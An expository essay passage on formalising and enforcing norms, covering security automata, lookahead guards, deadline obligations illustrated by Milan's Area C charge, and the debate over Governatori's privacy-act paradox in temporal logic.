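*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety properties that involve continuously changing quantities. Its enforcer can suppress, delay or insert events, even between clock ticks, but it may insert an event only when the output would otherwise violate the property.

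### Is history only a missing flag?

We could state the examination norm without sequences once each state recorded whether the second bell had rung. A sceptic could say the same of "no send after a read". If each state has a flag "has read", the norm forbids only one kind of transition, a send while the flag is true. On this view, the norm depends on history only because someone has described the state badly.

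For this norm the sceptic is right, and Schneider makes the same move himself. Because diagrams become unreadable when an automaton has many states, he offers a second notation with variables. The two-state automaton becomes a variable with the initial value 0 and three rules:

- If the variable is 0 and the event is not a read, change nothing.
- If the variable is 0 and the event is a read, set the variable to 1.
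- If the variable is 1 and the event is not a send, change nothing.

No rule covers a send when the variable is 1, so that transition is forbidden. A "has read" flag in the description of the system would store the same information as the monitor's variable. The dependence on order would then be in the rule that a read sets the flag. Something must still observe every read and update the flag. If the program can write to the flag, it can reset the flag after reading a file and then send any message. Schneider therefore requires that the program have no access to the monitor's variables.

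If each state records the entire history, a norm can be written as a list of forbidden transitions exactly when it is a safety property, because the forbidden transitions are those that lead to a history no continuation can make compliant. This approach can still fail, since the norm may not be a safety property or the states may need infinite memory.

Counting can require infinite memory. Suppose a program must never have sent more messages than it has received approvals. Let the flag have k possible values, and let each state record only the flag and the latest event. Consider the k + 1 histories that consist only of 1, 2, …, k + 1 approvals. At least two of them, with i and j approvals where i < j, must leave the flag at the same value. If the program then sends j messages, it complies with the rule after j approvals but violates it after i. The flag goes through the same values in both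 cases as the messages are sent, so any list of forbidden transitions classifies both runs the same way and is wrong about one of them.

Schneider gives a similar example, in which a variable must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values. He doesn't consider the problem serious in practice, because the policies of real systems seem to need only modest amounts of storage. The same seems true of the approvals, since no real program would run long enough to overflow a 64-bit counter, although such a counter has too many states to list one by one.

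Some everyday rules need memory that grows. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, discusses a daily limit on the total that a payment assistant may transfer to any one recipient. Each recipient needs only one counter per day, and it need not distinguish amounts above the limit. But new recipients can appear at any time, so the designer cannot fix the number of counters in advance. Ray proves a theorem that covers both limits on the flag. A gate that decides before each irreversible action can enforce exactly those safety policies (apart from one that no run satisfies) whose compliant histories its type of memory can recognise.

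Adding a flag does not work for norms that depend on the future. For the logging rule, one could add a flag "entry owed", which a read switches on and a log entry switches off. A run in which the program reads a file and then waits forever violates the rule, so at least one of its transitions would have to be on the list. But every transition in that run also occurs, after the same history, in a compliant run where the program later writes the log entry. For example, the first wait also occurs in the compliant run "read, wait, log". Listing any of these transitions would therefore classify a compliant run as a violation, while listing none would miss the actual violation.

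### Blocking the last event can be too late

Schneider's monitor can always halt the program to prevent a violation. Some systems have to keep running, and for them it may not be enough to block the event that would complete the violation. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies regimentation under this condition. In its model, every run is infinite and controlled by a guard, a function that takes the history so far and returns the set of states that may come next. The guard must be deadlock-free, which means that it always returns at least one state.

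One of their examples has six states and two possible runs:

- s0, s1, s2, s3, s3, s3, …
- s0, s4, s5, s5, s5, …

Let s1 be the state after the program has read the confidential file, s2 the state after it has written a summary, and s3 the state after it has sent the summary. The norm is never to be in s3. In s2, the program's only remaining action is to send the summary. On the other run, the program reads a public file in s4 and has finished in s5.

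The guard has a lookahead of W steps. It allows a next state if at least one path of W steps from the present begins with that state and contains no violation.

| Lookahead | At s0 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | The path to s1 contains no violation, so the guard allows s1. | The program reaches s2, where the guard blocks the send. Nothing else is possible, and the system deadlocks. |
| 2 steps | The path to s2 contains no violation, so the guard allows s1. | At s1, the guard detects that s3 follows s2. It blocks s2, and the system deadlocks. |
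| 3 steps | The path through s1 reaches s3, so the guard allows only s4. | The program reads the public file and complies forever. |

With a lookahead of one or two steps, the guard prevents the message but leaves the program stuck because of the choice of file at the start. Whether blocking a send is too late therefore depends on the norm and on what else the system can do at that point.

At the road bottleneck, one step of lookahead is enough. Either car can wait in any state, so a guard that blocks a forbidden move always leaves the option of staying put. More generally, according to Alechina and colleagues, one step of lookahead enforces a norm that forbids certain states if every state can repeat and a compliant run exists from each initial state.

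Without that option, the lookahead can be long. If a norm forbids certain states in a finite system, a next state is safe only if some infinite run from it avoids them. Such a run eventually returns to a state it has visited before, so there must be a loop without forbidden states. The guard can find such a loop within as many steps as the system has states, which gives an upper bound on the lookahead. For some norms, the lookahead has to be as long as the longest path in the system that never repeats a state.

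Alechina and colleagues prove that, for safety norms written with "always" and "next", a guard that looks far enough ahead achieves perfect enforcement, allowing all the compliant runs and no others. For a subclass of these norms, those of the form "always ψ" where ψ contains no temporal operator except "next", the guard needs to look only one step ahead. Before the system starts, an algorithm works backwards from the states that violate the norm and lists the states to prohibit. In the example, s3 is a violation, s2 leads only to s3, and s1 leads only to s2, so all three are on the list. The state s0 is not, because it also leads to s4. During the run, the guard only checks whether the next state is on the list. Computing the list takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of transitions.

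Adding the sceptic's "has read" flag to the state turns "no send after a read" into a norm that forbids certain states, so the designer can compute such a list for it. The list shows whether the program can still continue without a violation, which the flag alone does not. Computing the list requires a complete model of what the system can do, whereas Schneider's automaton can run alongside a program even if nobody knows anything about that program.

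Liveness norms are different because a guard may be unable to enforce them perfectly. Suppose a system can stay in its initial state indefinitely or move permanently to a second state, and the norm is that it must eventually move. A guard that allows every compliant run must let the system stay any finite number of times. At every point it therefore allows one more stay, so it also allows the system to stay forever, which violates the norm.

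A guard can still enforce it imperfectly by removing the option to stay after a certain number of steps. The system then has to move, because runs in this model never end, whereas a program under Schneider's monitor could stop. Such a guard replaces "eventually" with a deadline, and any deadline rules out some runs that would have complied a step later.

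## Paying the Milan traffic charge before the deadline

Many legal duties come with a deadline. For example, a driver who enters the centre of Milan during charging hours must pay a fee within a fixed time. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021) uses a version of this rule to introduce T-NORM, a model for writing norms so that a program can detect when somebody has fulfilled or violated them. In this version, anyone who enters the limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. must pay 6 euros within 24 hours.

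The city's own rule has two deadlines. According to Comune di Milano's *Approvazione del Disciplinare dei sistemi di pagamento, di comunicazione e di registrazione* (2026), the ordinary charge for entering on a working day between 7.30 and 19.30 is 7.50 euros, payable by the end of the following day. A driver who misses this deadline can still pay 22.50 euros by the end of the seventh day. Anyone who has not paid by then risks the fine for unauthorised entry, which Milano Post's *Perché una multa da 83 euro in Area C a Milano arriva* (2026) puts at 83 euros, or about 110 with costs. The 6 euros in the T-NORM paper are probably an illustration, since the charge rose directly from 5 euros to 7.50 in October 2023, according to VareseNews' *Da lunedì 30 ottobre aumenta Area C* (2023).

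### The four parts of a conditional norm

In their 2018 survey, Alechina, Dastani and Logan write a conditional obligation as (cond, O(φ), d, san):

- cond is the condition that brings the obligation into force, here entering the zone.
- φ is what the agent has to bring about, here the payment.
- d is the deadline.
- san is the sanction, which becomes true in the state where the violation occurs.

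The first three are combinations of atomic propositions without temporal operators. Once in force, the obligation stays in force even if the condition stops being true, so a driver who has left the zone still has to pay. The driver fulfills the obligation by reaching a state where φ is true before the deadline, and violates it if the deadline comes first.

A conditional prohibition (cond, P(φ), d, san) has the same parts, but φ is what the agent must avoid until the deadline. In one of T-NORM's examples, a person who tests positive for Covid-19 may not leave the house for the next 15 days. The condition is the positive test, φ is leaving the house, and d is the end of the 15 days. If d comes before φ, the person has complied.

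Fornara and colleagues argue that a prohibition can't be treated as an obligation to refrain from an action when the action has a time limit. One payment fulfils an obligation to pay, but staying at home on one occasion does not fulfil a prohibition on leaving.

### The violation formula

A state violates a conditional obligation if the deadline d arrives in that state, φ is false, and the obligation is still open. The obligation is still open if the condition was true in some earlier state and neither φ nor d has been true from that state through the state just before the current one. The survey also counts a violation if the condition becomes true in the deadline state, which leaves the agent no time.

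In symbols, the formula is

d ∧ ¬φ ∧ ((X⁻¹(¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (cond ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ cond).

The operator X⁻¹ means "in the previous state", and S is the "since" operator from the examination example. The formula for a conditional prohibition differs only in that it begins with φ ∧ ¬d instead of d ∧ ¬φ. Both norms concern whether φ or d happens first.

For the Milan charge, cond is "enter", φ is "pay" and d is "deadline", and each state records only the latest event. The deadline is counted from the entry, so it must come after it, which leaves three possible orders for one entry, one payment and one deadline. The table shows where the formula is true.

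| Run | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter, pay, deadline | false | false | false |
| enter, deadline, pay | false | true | false |
| pay, enter, deadline | false | false | true |

In the run "enter, pay, deadline", the payment comes between the entry and the deadline, so nothing is open when the deadline arrives.

In "enter, deadline, pay", the violation occurs at position 2, when the city's deadline passes at midnight. The driver does nothing then. Adding "deadline" to a list of forbidden events would wrongly count drivers who paid on time as violators, since the deadline passes for them too, and no driver can prevent it from passing. The late payment at position 3 is not a violation, but it does not remove the earlier one.

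The city lets late payers settle for 22.50 euros, and a second norm can express this. In the 2018 definition, the sanction is an ordinary proposition, so it can be the condition of another norm. The first norm is (enter, O(pay 7.50), midnight after the next day, late), and the second is (late, O(pay 22.50), midnight after the seventh day, fined). Missing the first deadline makes "late" true, which brings the second obligation into force.

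Under this definition, a conditional norm ends as soon as the agent violates it, unless the condition becomes true again. If a person with a positive test leaves the house twice in the 15 days, only the first outing counts as a violation, whereas in everyday usage both would. The run is a violation either way, so the difference matters only if the sanction is supposed to grow with the number of outings.

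### One state, two verdicts

Suppose a model of the system has the states "has just entered", "has just paid" and "deadline has just passed". The driver can go from the first to the third directly or through the second. The third state is the same either way, but it is a violation only if the driver skipped the payment. A designer who marks violations on the states of this model would have to punish either everyone who reaches the deadline or nobody.

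Alechina, Dastani and Logan's *Reasoning about Normative Update* deals with this by unfolding the model into a tree of histories, like the one for the examination norm. The deadline state then appears once after "pay" and once directly after "enter", and only the second copy gets the sanction. To regiment the norm instead, the designer removes the branch that contains that copy.

One can also ask what an agent can achieve within a given limit on sanctions. For example, can a driver go shopping in the centre and get home without paying the charge and with at most one fine? The paper proves that questions of this type are PSPACE-complete. A checker cannot assess each state of the original model separately, because the number of sanctions on a run depends on which obligations and prohibitions were already in force. The hardness proof uses this dependence. It builds a system that first chooses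 a truth value for each variable of a logical formula and later evaluates the formula. Conditional prohibitions make it a violation to treat a variable as false after choosing "true", or the reverse, so the norms store the earlier choices, which the states do not record.

### From a question about the future to one about the past

When a car enters the zone, nobody can know yet whether the sequence of events will violate the norm, because that depends on whether the driver pays later. If the rule only required drivers to pay eventually, we might never know whether a driver had violated it. The same is true of a rule that a program must eventually log every read. Fornara and colleagues note that an agent cannot violate an obligation that has no deadline, so such an obligation gives no incentive to act.

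A driver who has not yet paid can still do so before the deadline. At the deadline, the history of events determines whether the driver has paid, so the violation formula needs no future operator. The norm is a safety property because every violating run contains a deadline after which no continuation can make it compliant.

Until then the case remains undecided. In Milan, a driver who enters at 7.30 has 40 and a half hours to pay, and one who enters at 19.30 has 28 and a half. A violation also requires the deadline to occur at some point in the run. This is no problem for clock times, but T-NORM also allows ordinary events as deadlines. If drivers have to pay before they leave a car park, a driver who never leaves does not violate the norm, even without paying.

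Stopping the driver would not keep the deadline from passing, so preventing a violation means making sure the charge is paid. Drivers can link their number plate to an account with Telepass, an Italian toll-payment service, which pays the charge automatically whenever the gates register the car. As long as the payment goes through, a driver who forgets about the charge does not violate the norm. An enforcer that writes a missing log entry itself just before the time limit uses the same method.

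### When the formula misses the intended runs

The formula classifies "pay, enter, deadline" as a violation because "pay" is true only at position 1, before the obligation comes into force. No payment is made between the entry and the deadline.

Whether the city would agree depends on the ticket. Comune di Milano distinguishes buying a ticket from activating it, which means linking it to a number plate. A daily ticket covers one day's entries, either on the day of activation or on the day before. A driver can therefore activate one before entering the zone on the same day, but a daily ticket activated on Monday does not cover an entry on Tuesday. A driver can activate a multi-entry ticket, which costs 45 or 90 euros, well in advance, and it remains valid until the credit runs out. Someone who activates such a ticket on Monday and first enters on Thursday has complied with the city's rules,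 yet under the formula a violation occurs at midnight at the end of Friday.

The problem is the proposition chosen for φ, not the temporal operators. φ describes the act of paying, but the city cares whether the car has a valid ticket. If φ instead means "a valid ticket covers this car", it is already true when the car enters, and the formula produces no violation at the deadline. But then something has to make φ false again when the ticket expires or the credit runs out. Otherwise a single payment of 7.50 euros would cover the car forever, the same fault that made one month's rent count for every month in an earlier logic of obligations.

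The formula itself can also be wrong. The version in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013) lacks the operator X⁻¹. Without it, "since" requires that the deadline has not arrived in any state after the entry, including the present one, but the formula also requires that the deadline arrives in the present state. These requirements conflict unless the entry and the deadline occur in the same state, so the formula detects violations only in that case. It does not detect "enter, deadline, pay". The paper's definition in words is correct, and the 2018 survey includes the missing operator. A monitor that implemented the earlier formula literally would almost never have reported an unpaid charge, and testing it on a few short runs like the ones above would have revealed the error.

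The formula can also report a violation wrongly when a driver enters more than once. Suppose a driver enters on Monday and pays that evening, then enters again on Tuesday and pays on Wednesday. Both payments are on time. But Monday's deadline passes at midnight on Tuesday night, before the driver has paid for Tuesday's entry. If the model has only one proposition "deadline", the formula applies Monday's deadline to Tuesday's entry and reports a violation. The designer needs a separate copy of the norm for each entry, with its own deadline and payment.

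### How T-NORM monitors the payment

T-NORM creates these copies while the system runs. Fornara and colleagues prefer it to temporal logic, which they consider too limited for computing automatically how norms develop over time. This seems too pessimistic for a single entry, since the formula above is enough and can be checked quickly on a log. T-NORM's advantage is that its norms can refer to particular cars, owners, amounts and clock times, which plain propositions cannot.

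A conditional T-NORM norm consists of two nested rules. The outer rule describes the event that activates the norm. The inner rule describes the regulated action, an optional deadline, and the consequences of acting in time or failing to. Designers write "fulfils" or "violates" in these consequences instead of labelling the norm as an obligation or a prohibition. For example, paying the Milan charge before the deadline fulfils the norm, while leaving the house before the deadline violates the Covid-19 rule.

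To monitor a norm, T-NORM translates it into three production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". For the Milan charge, they work as follows:

1. If a car enters the zone during charging hours, calculate the deadline as 24 hours later and create a record of the obligation, with the car's owner as the person responsible.
2. If someone pays the city 6 euros for that entry before the deadline, mark the obligation as fulfilled.
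3. If the deadline arrives and the obligation is not yet fulfilled, mark it as violated.

Suppose a car enters at 10 a.m. on Monday. The first rule creates an obligation with a deadline of 10 a.m. on Tuesday. If a payment arrives on Monday evening, the second rule applies, whether the owner or somebody else paid. If no payment arrives by the deadline, the third rule applies. A payment at noon on Tuesday is too late for the second rule, so the obligation remains violated.

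The record created by the first rule works like a "payment owed" flag in the system's state. Unlike a fixed flag, each entry gets its own record, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance how many cars will come. In the example with entries on Monday and Tuesday, each payment belongs to its own entry and each entry has its own deadline, so the false violation disappears.

The program keeps events in one database and obligations in another. Whenever a new event arrives, including the passing of a deadline, the program first runs a reasoner for OWL, a standard language for describing categories and their relations. The reasoner adds what follows logically from the events. For instance, if selling a product implies transferring its ownership, a sale also fulfils an obligation to transfer ownership. The program then applies the production rules and waits for the next event.

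OWL reasoning could not detect the unpaid charge without these rules, because it makes an "open-world" assumption, under which a fact missing from the database is unknown, not false. If no payment is on record, it cannot infer that the driver failed to pay. The production rules treat a missing payment as not made, and the third rule depends on this. They will therefore report a violation falsely if the driver pays on time but the payment is entered into the database after the deadline.

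Exceptions have their own rules, which run before the others. For example, ambulances do not have to pay, so when one enters the zone, the exception prevents the first rule from creating an obligation. The designer can add such an exception later without rewriting the norm.

The norm still has to match the law it is meant to represent. The second rule compares the time of the payment with the deadline but not with the time of the entry, so an advance payment could meet its time conditions. But the payment's record must name the entry it is for, so somebody would have to add that link after the driver enters. Repeated entries on one day are also charged differently. Under the T-NORM version, a driver who enters three times in a day has three obligations and owes 18 euros, while in Milan a single payment of 7.50 euros covers all three entries.

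## Personal data collected without authorisation and later destroyed

A Milan driver who misses the deadline has violated the norm, and paying later does not change that. Under some laws, however, a later act can excuse an earlier violation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, uses such a law to argue that temporal logic might not suit real norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on the Australian Privacy Principles, with three rules:

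- Nobody may collect personal information (A) unless a court order authorises it (C).
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information (D) unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Under the act's definitions, no information is both personal and medical. Suppose a company without a court order collects some of each on the same day, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the collection of personal information. But the company never had permission for that collection, so it was also banned from collecting medical information, and it broke that ban.

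Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. The debate is about whether LTL formulas can reproduce this answer, which no participant disputes.

### Obligations that arise from a violation

The second rule resembles what deontic logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* defines this as an obligation that applies if something wrong is true. For example, you should return library books on time, but if you don't, you must pay a fine.

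Such obligations are hard to formalise. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday anyway. You ought to keep the promise, and if you keep it, you ought not to apologise on Saturday. If you break it, you ought to apologise, and you do break it. These statements seem consistent, but Standard Deontic Logic, the usual textbook system, derives a contradiction from them. In this system, the duty to keep the promise and the duty not to apologise if you keep it together imply that you ought not to apologise. Because you broke the promise, it also follows that you ought to apologise, and the system does not allow both obligations at once.

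We avoid the contradiction if we only classify runs. "Break the promise, apologise" is a possible run, and we can rank it below "keep the promise" and above "break the promise, say nothing".

Governatori distinguishes compensatory obligations from contrary-to-duty obligations in general. Only an actual violation triggers a compensatory obligation. If the usually forbidden act were enough, a company that collected personal information under a court order would have to destroy it. Fulfilling a compensatory obligation makes the situation legal again, though less ideal than if the violation had never happened.

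### Four formulas and a run that satisfies them

To translate the act into LTL, Governatori needs formulas for "forbidden" and "permitted". He writes "A is forbidden" as G¬A, meaning that A never happens. Deontic logic usually treats a permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes the negation of G¬A, which is equivalent to FA and means that A happens now or later.

Compensation cannot be expressed with a condition of the form G¬A ∧ A ("A is forbidden and A happens"), which can never be true because G includes the present moment. Governatori instead defines a new operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some position and ψ holds at that position or later. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, point out that ordinary LTL can express this operator, since φ ⊗ ψ is equivalent to Gφ ∨ F(¬φ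 ∧ Fψ).

The act then becomes four formulas:

| | Formula | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates. |
| N2 | C → FA | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted. |
| N3 | G¬A → G¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. |
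| N4 | FA → FD | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. |

In t₁, the company collects both kinds of information, so A and D are true. In t₂, it destroys the personal information, so B is true. Nothing happens after that, and C is false throughout the run.

All four formulas are true at t₁:

- N1 is true because A happens and B follows.
- N2 is true because there is no court order.
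- N3 is true because A happens, which makes G¬A false.
- N4 is true because both A and D happen.

The formulas are also true at every later state, because nobody collects anything after t₁. The run therefore counts as compliant, although the company broke the medical-data rule. Governatori calls this a paradox and concludes that LTL might not be suitable for modelling norms and legal reasoning.

He concedes that only one formalisation has failed, not LTL as such, but he considers that formalisation "extremely intuitive". He also agrees that F is a questionable way to express permission, but he sees no other way to express it in LTL, and the medical-data rule depends on a permission.

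He traces the paradox to the way many logics define permission. Once the company destroys the data, its situation is legal again to some degree. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", then the original violation counts as permitted. Standard Deontic Logic has the same problem, so the paradox is not specific to temporal logic.

### "Permitted" does not mean "will happen"

Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply that the translation causes the problem. Being allowed to collect personal information is different from collecting it at some point. The translation treats the two as the same in N2 and N4, and N3 stops restricting medical data as soon as the company has collected personal data, even illegally.

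The formulas also fit the act badly in other runs. An investigator who obtains a court order and never uses it has done nothing wrong, but violates N2. If Governatori's company collects only the personal information and destroys it unread, the run is weakly compliant by his own classification, meaning that it contains a violation for which the company has compensated. But the run violates N4, because A happens and D never does. If the company commits a further offence by also collecting medical information illegally, the run satisfies all four formulas.

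N3 and N4 together require a company to collect medical information at some point if and only if it collects personal information at some point. The act contains no such requirement, so this equivalence is a problem, although Governatori, in a footnote, calls it harmless for the purpose of his paper.

Alechina and colleagues don't translate the words "forbidden" and "permitted" at all. They describe the runs in each class directly:

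- Fully compliant: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment, either there is a court order or nobody collects anything.
- Weakly compliant: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). Somebody collects personal information without authorisation at least once, a destruction follows every time, and nobody collects medical information without authorisation.
- Violating: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))). Somebody collects medical information without authorisation, or collects personal information without authorisation and no destruction follows.

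They state that every run belongs to exactly one class. To verify this, we can sort runs by their unauthorised collections:

| Medical information | Personal information | Class |
|---|---|---|
| at least one collection | any | violating |
| none | none | fully compliant |
| none | at least one collection, with a destruction after each | weakly compliant |
| none | at least one collection with no destruction after it | violating |

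Every possible run belongs to exactly one row. The formula for full compliance is true in exactly the second row, the formula for weak compliance in exactly the third, and the formula for violations in exactly the first and fourth. ("After" includes the same moment, because F does.) Governatori's run belongs to the first row, so it is a violation under the formulas, which matches the lawyers' answer.

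This refutes the claim that LTL cannot classify the runs in Governatori's example. However, he anticipates this kind of reply and objects to it. He writes that one could list all the compliant paths of a system and construct formulas from them, but people would first have to work out which norms apply when. Checking the system against those formulas would then always succeed, and we would learn nothing from it.

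The second half of this objection does not apply to Alechina's formulas. She and her co-authors derived them from the act rather than from a particular system's behaviour, so a system can fail the check, as the company in Governatori's example does.

To write the formulas, someone had to notice that "permitted to collect personal information" amounts to "has a court order" and replace the first phrase with the second. Suppose parliament amends the act so that a person's consent also permits the collection. Only one rule in the act changes. The medical-data rule needs no change because it refers to the permission. In the formulas, however, someone has to find every C, which stands for having a court order, and replace it with "C or consent". Defining an atom "permitted" once and using it throughout reduces this work, but the designer still has to update that definition when the law changes.

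### Later answers

Neither side has changed its position much. The 2018 survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan repeats their reply and adds that a weakly compliant run would deserve a small sanction. In the abstract of a talk from 2017 or later, Governatori still argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the expected legal ones. The abstract gives no new argument and does not discuss Alechina's formulas.

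Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni of TU Wien made further progress in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* by distinguishing two meanings of "representing a norm in LTL". An explicit representation is an LTL operator that behaves like "obligatory" in deontic logic, which is what Governatori was looking for. An implicit representation is a formula that is true of exactly the runs that comply, which is what Alechina and her co-authors provided.

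Neufeld and her co-authors prove that an explicit representation is impossible. Suppose a formula expressed "p is obligatory when q" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Its negation would express "p is not obligatory when q". This is a permission, which nobody can violate, so every run complies with it. A run that complies with the obligation would then satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

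The proof uses nothing about time and works for any logic in which a formula and its negation cannot both be true, so it does not reveal a weakness specific to LTL. It shows that one formula cannot both express that an obligation exists and pick out the runs that comply with it. Governatori was right that LTL has no operator for "obligatory" in this sense, but a designer can do without one in his example, as Alechina argued.

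Neufeld and colleagues also address the objection that people have to do the legal reasoning first. Their algorithm takes norms written in a deontic logic with exceptions, uses a theorem prover to check whether each combination of atomic propositions breaks a norm, and outputs an LTL formula that excludes the combinations that do. The privacy act has four propositions and therefore 16 combinations, and each further proposition doubles the number.

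This automates the treatment of exceptions, but the algorithm handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. It classifies each state by itself, so it can't take into account that the company destroys the data two days after collecting it. In a later paper from the same group, *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) train agents to minimise penalties for violations, and report that this captures contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and temporal obligations in their case studies.

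Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, add "obligatory" and "forbidden" to a temporal logic that allows defaults. In their logic, a permission is explicit evidence that a prohibition does not apply, whether or not the permitted act ever happens. They don't discuss the privacy act, but one could write its medical-data rule as "without explicit permission to collect personal information, collecting medical information is forbidden". Destroying the data would not create such a permission, so the paradox would not arise.

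Reasoning in the full logic can require memory that grows exponentially with the input. But a fragment that covers all the examples in the paper can be translated into LTL with only a polynomial increase in length. The translation replaces "p is obligatory" with a new atom that records that the obligation is in force. A violation is then a state where the atom is true and p is false. The impossibility proof does not apply to this atom because it does not also have to pick out the compliant runs.

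A designer can therefore write norms in a language with permissions and exceptions and let a program translate them into LTL. This also reduces the risk of mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) warns that translating norms into LTL by hand invites human error, and N2 to N4 are good examples.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Alechina's formulas classify complete, infinite runs, but a monitor only has the history so far. Suppose a company collected personal information without authorisation a month ago and has not destroyed it. The run violates the norm if the company never destroys the information. No finite history can confirm that it never will, since it could still destroy the information tomorrow.

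The 2018 survey describes a way to deal with such cases, which it takes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's work on checking programs while they run. Their monitor gives one of three verdicts on a history:

- Satisfied: every possible continuation leads to a run that satisfies the norm.
- Violated: every possible continuation leads to a run that violates it.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy the norm and others violate it.

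They show how to construct such a monitor for any LTL formula. The monitor is a finite automaton and reaches a verdict as early as the history allows. In the worst case, its number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

The following table applies the same idea to each of the three classes. All the histories are without a court order.

| History so far | Fully compliant | Weakly compliant | Violating |
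|---|---|---|---|
| nothing collected | possible | possible | possible |
| personal information collected | impossible | possible | possible |
| personal information collected, then destroyed unread | impossible | possible | possible |
| medical information collected | impossible | impossible | certain |

Governatori's run, the disputed one, reaches the last row at t₁. This makes it easy to monitor, because a monitor can report the violation immediately, before anyone knows whether the company will destroy the personal information.

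The compensation rule is much harder to monitor. By itself, it is the formula G((¬C ∧ A) → FB). After any history, the company can still satisfy the formula by destroying the data and never collecting any again, or violate it by collecting more data without authorisation and never destroying it. The verdict is therefore always inconclusive, and the monitor can never establish compliance or a violation. The rule is a liveness property, like the rule that a program must eventually log every read.

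In runtime verification, a norm is called monitorable if every history has at least one finite continuation after which the verdict is conclusive. The compensation rule is not monitorable, but the act as a whole is, because after any history somebody could collect medical information without authorisation, which would make the verdict conclusive. So a norm can be monitorable even though a monitor misses an entire category of violations. Here, the monitor would never report a company that keeps illegally collected personal information forever.

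Alechina and her co-authors mention two improvements in a footnote, one of which is to stop treating B as a single event. The act requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it, which can be written as ¬Read U Destroyed. The violation is certain as soon as the company reads the information without having destroyed it, but the case stays open while the company has done neither.

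The other improvement is a time limit. If each state represents one day and the company has three days to destroy the information, the rule becomes

G((¬C ∧ A) → (B ∨ XB ∨ XXB ∨ XXXB)).

If the third day after the collection passes without a destruction, the violation is certain. The deadline turns the rule into a safety property, as it did for the Milan charge. The monitor only has to store the number of days since the oldest collection not yet followed by a destruction. It will never report "satisfied" for the rule as a whole, because the company could always collect more data, but it determines within three days of each collection whether a destruction followed in time.

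A chain of compensations needs a deadline at every step. In the survey's example, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days. If the customer misses this deadline, they must pay 5 per cent interest on top within 15 days, and if they miss that one too, they must pay 10 per cent within a month. A monitor can report a violation of the original obligation after the first missed deadline, but it must wait until the last deadline has passed to report that the customer has failed to compensate.

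### One destruction for many collections

The formulas also do not specify which data must be destroyed, and adding a deadline does not fix this. Suppose a company collects its customers' addresses on Monday and its employees' addresses on Tuesday, both without authorisation, and destroys only the customers' addresses on Wednesday. The formula for weak compliance requires B to happen after each A. Wednesday's destruction comes after both collections, so the run counts as weakly compliant even though the company still has its employees' addresses.

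If the company destroys the customers' addresses on Tuesday and collects the employees' addresses on Wednesday, the run violates the norm, because no destruction follows the second collection. In both runs the company collects two files and destroys the same one, so the formulas classify the runs differently only because two unrelated events occur in a different order.

Governatori's operator ⊗ has the same problem, since one destruction still counts for several collections. One could defend both versions by reading B as "the company has destroyed everything it collected illegally". The formulas are then correct, but whoever sets the value of B must keep track of every collection and do the matching outside the formulas.

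Other formalisms have similar difficulties. In an example from Soldà and colleagues, anyone who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month. The obligation to pay is either in force or not, so someone who breaks quarantine on three days and then pays once has no further obligation. Mellema and Dignum number their violations but note that their framework cannot have two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. If data are collected on two different days and must be destroyed within three days of each collection, the framework would need two such obligations.

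The simplest way to match collections with destructions is for the monitor to keep a counter, adding one for each unauthorised collection and subtracting one for each destruction, without going below zero. Without a deadline, no finite automaton, and therefore no LTL formula, can do this, because the number of open collections can exceed any fixed number of states. The rule against sending more messages than approvals received had the same problem.

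A finite automaton can detect violations if destruction has a deadline and the number of collections per day is limited. Suppose the company collects data at most once a day and has three days to destroy each collection. At the end of any day, only the collections from that day and the two days before can still be open without a violation. The monitor records whether each of these three days has an open collection, so it needs at most eight states, plus one for a violation. Each destruction closes the oldest open collection.

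But equal numbers do not guarantee that the company has destroyed the right data. If it destroys the customers' addresses on Wednesday and a backup of the same addresses on Thursday, the counter returns to zero while the employees' addresses remain. The events therefore need to identify the data. For every item x, the rule would be

G((collect(x) ∧ ¬authorised(x)) → (¬read(x) U destroy(x))),

with a time limit added as before. This also corrects a problem with C, which is simply true or false at each moment. In Alechina's formulas, a court order for one person's data would authorise the company to collect everybody's.

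If the designer knows all the possible items in advance, say ten files, ordinary LTL can express the rule with a copy of the formula for each file. If new items can appear at any time, the rule needs "for every x", which LTL does not have. The monitor can then create a record for each unauthorised collection and close it when the company destroys that item, much as T-NORM creates a separate obligation each time a car enters the centre of Milan.

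The accuracy of the records depends on the identifiers. If an employee copies the addresses into a spreadsheet and the company then destroys the original file, the monitor will close the record unless someone has given the spreadsheet the same identifier.

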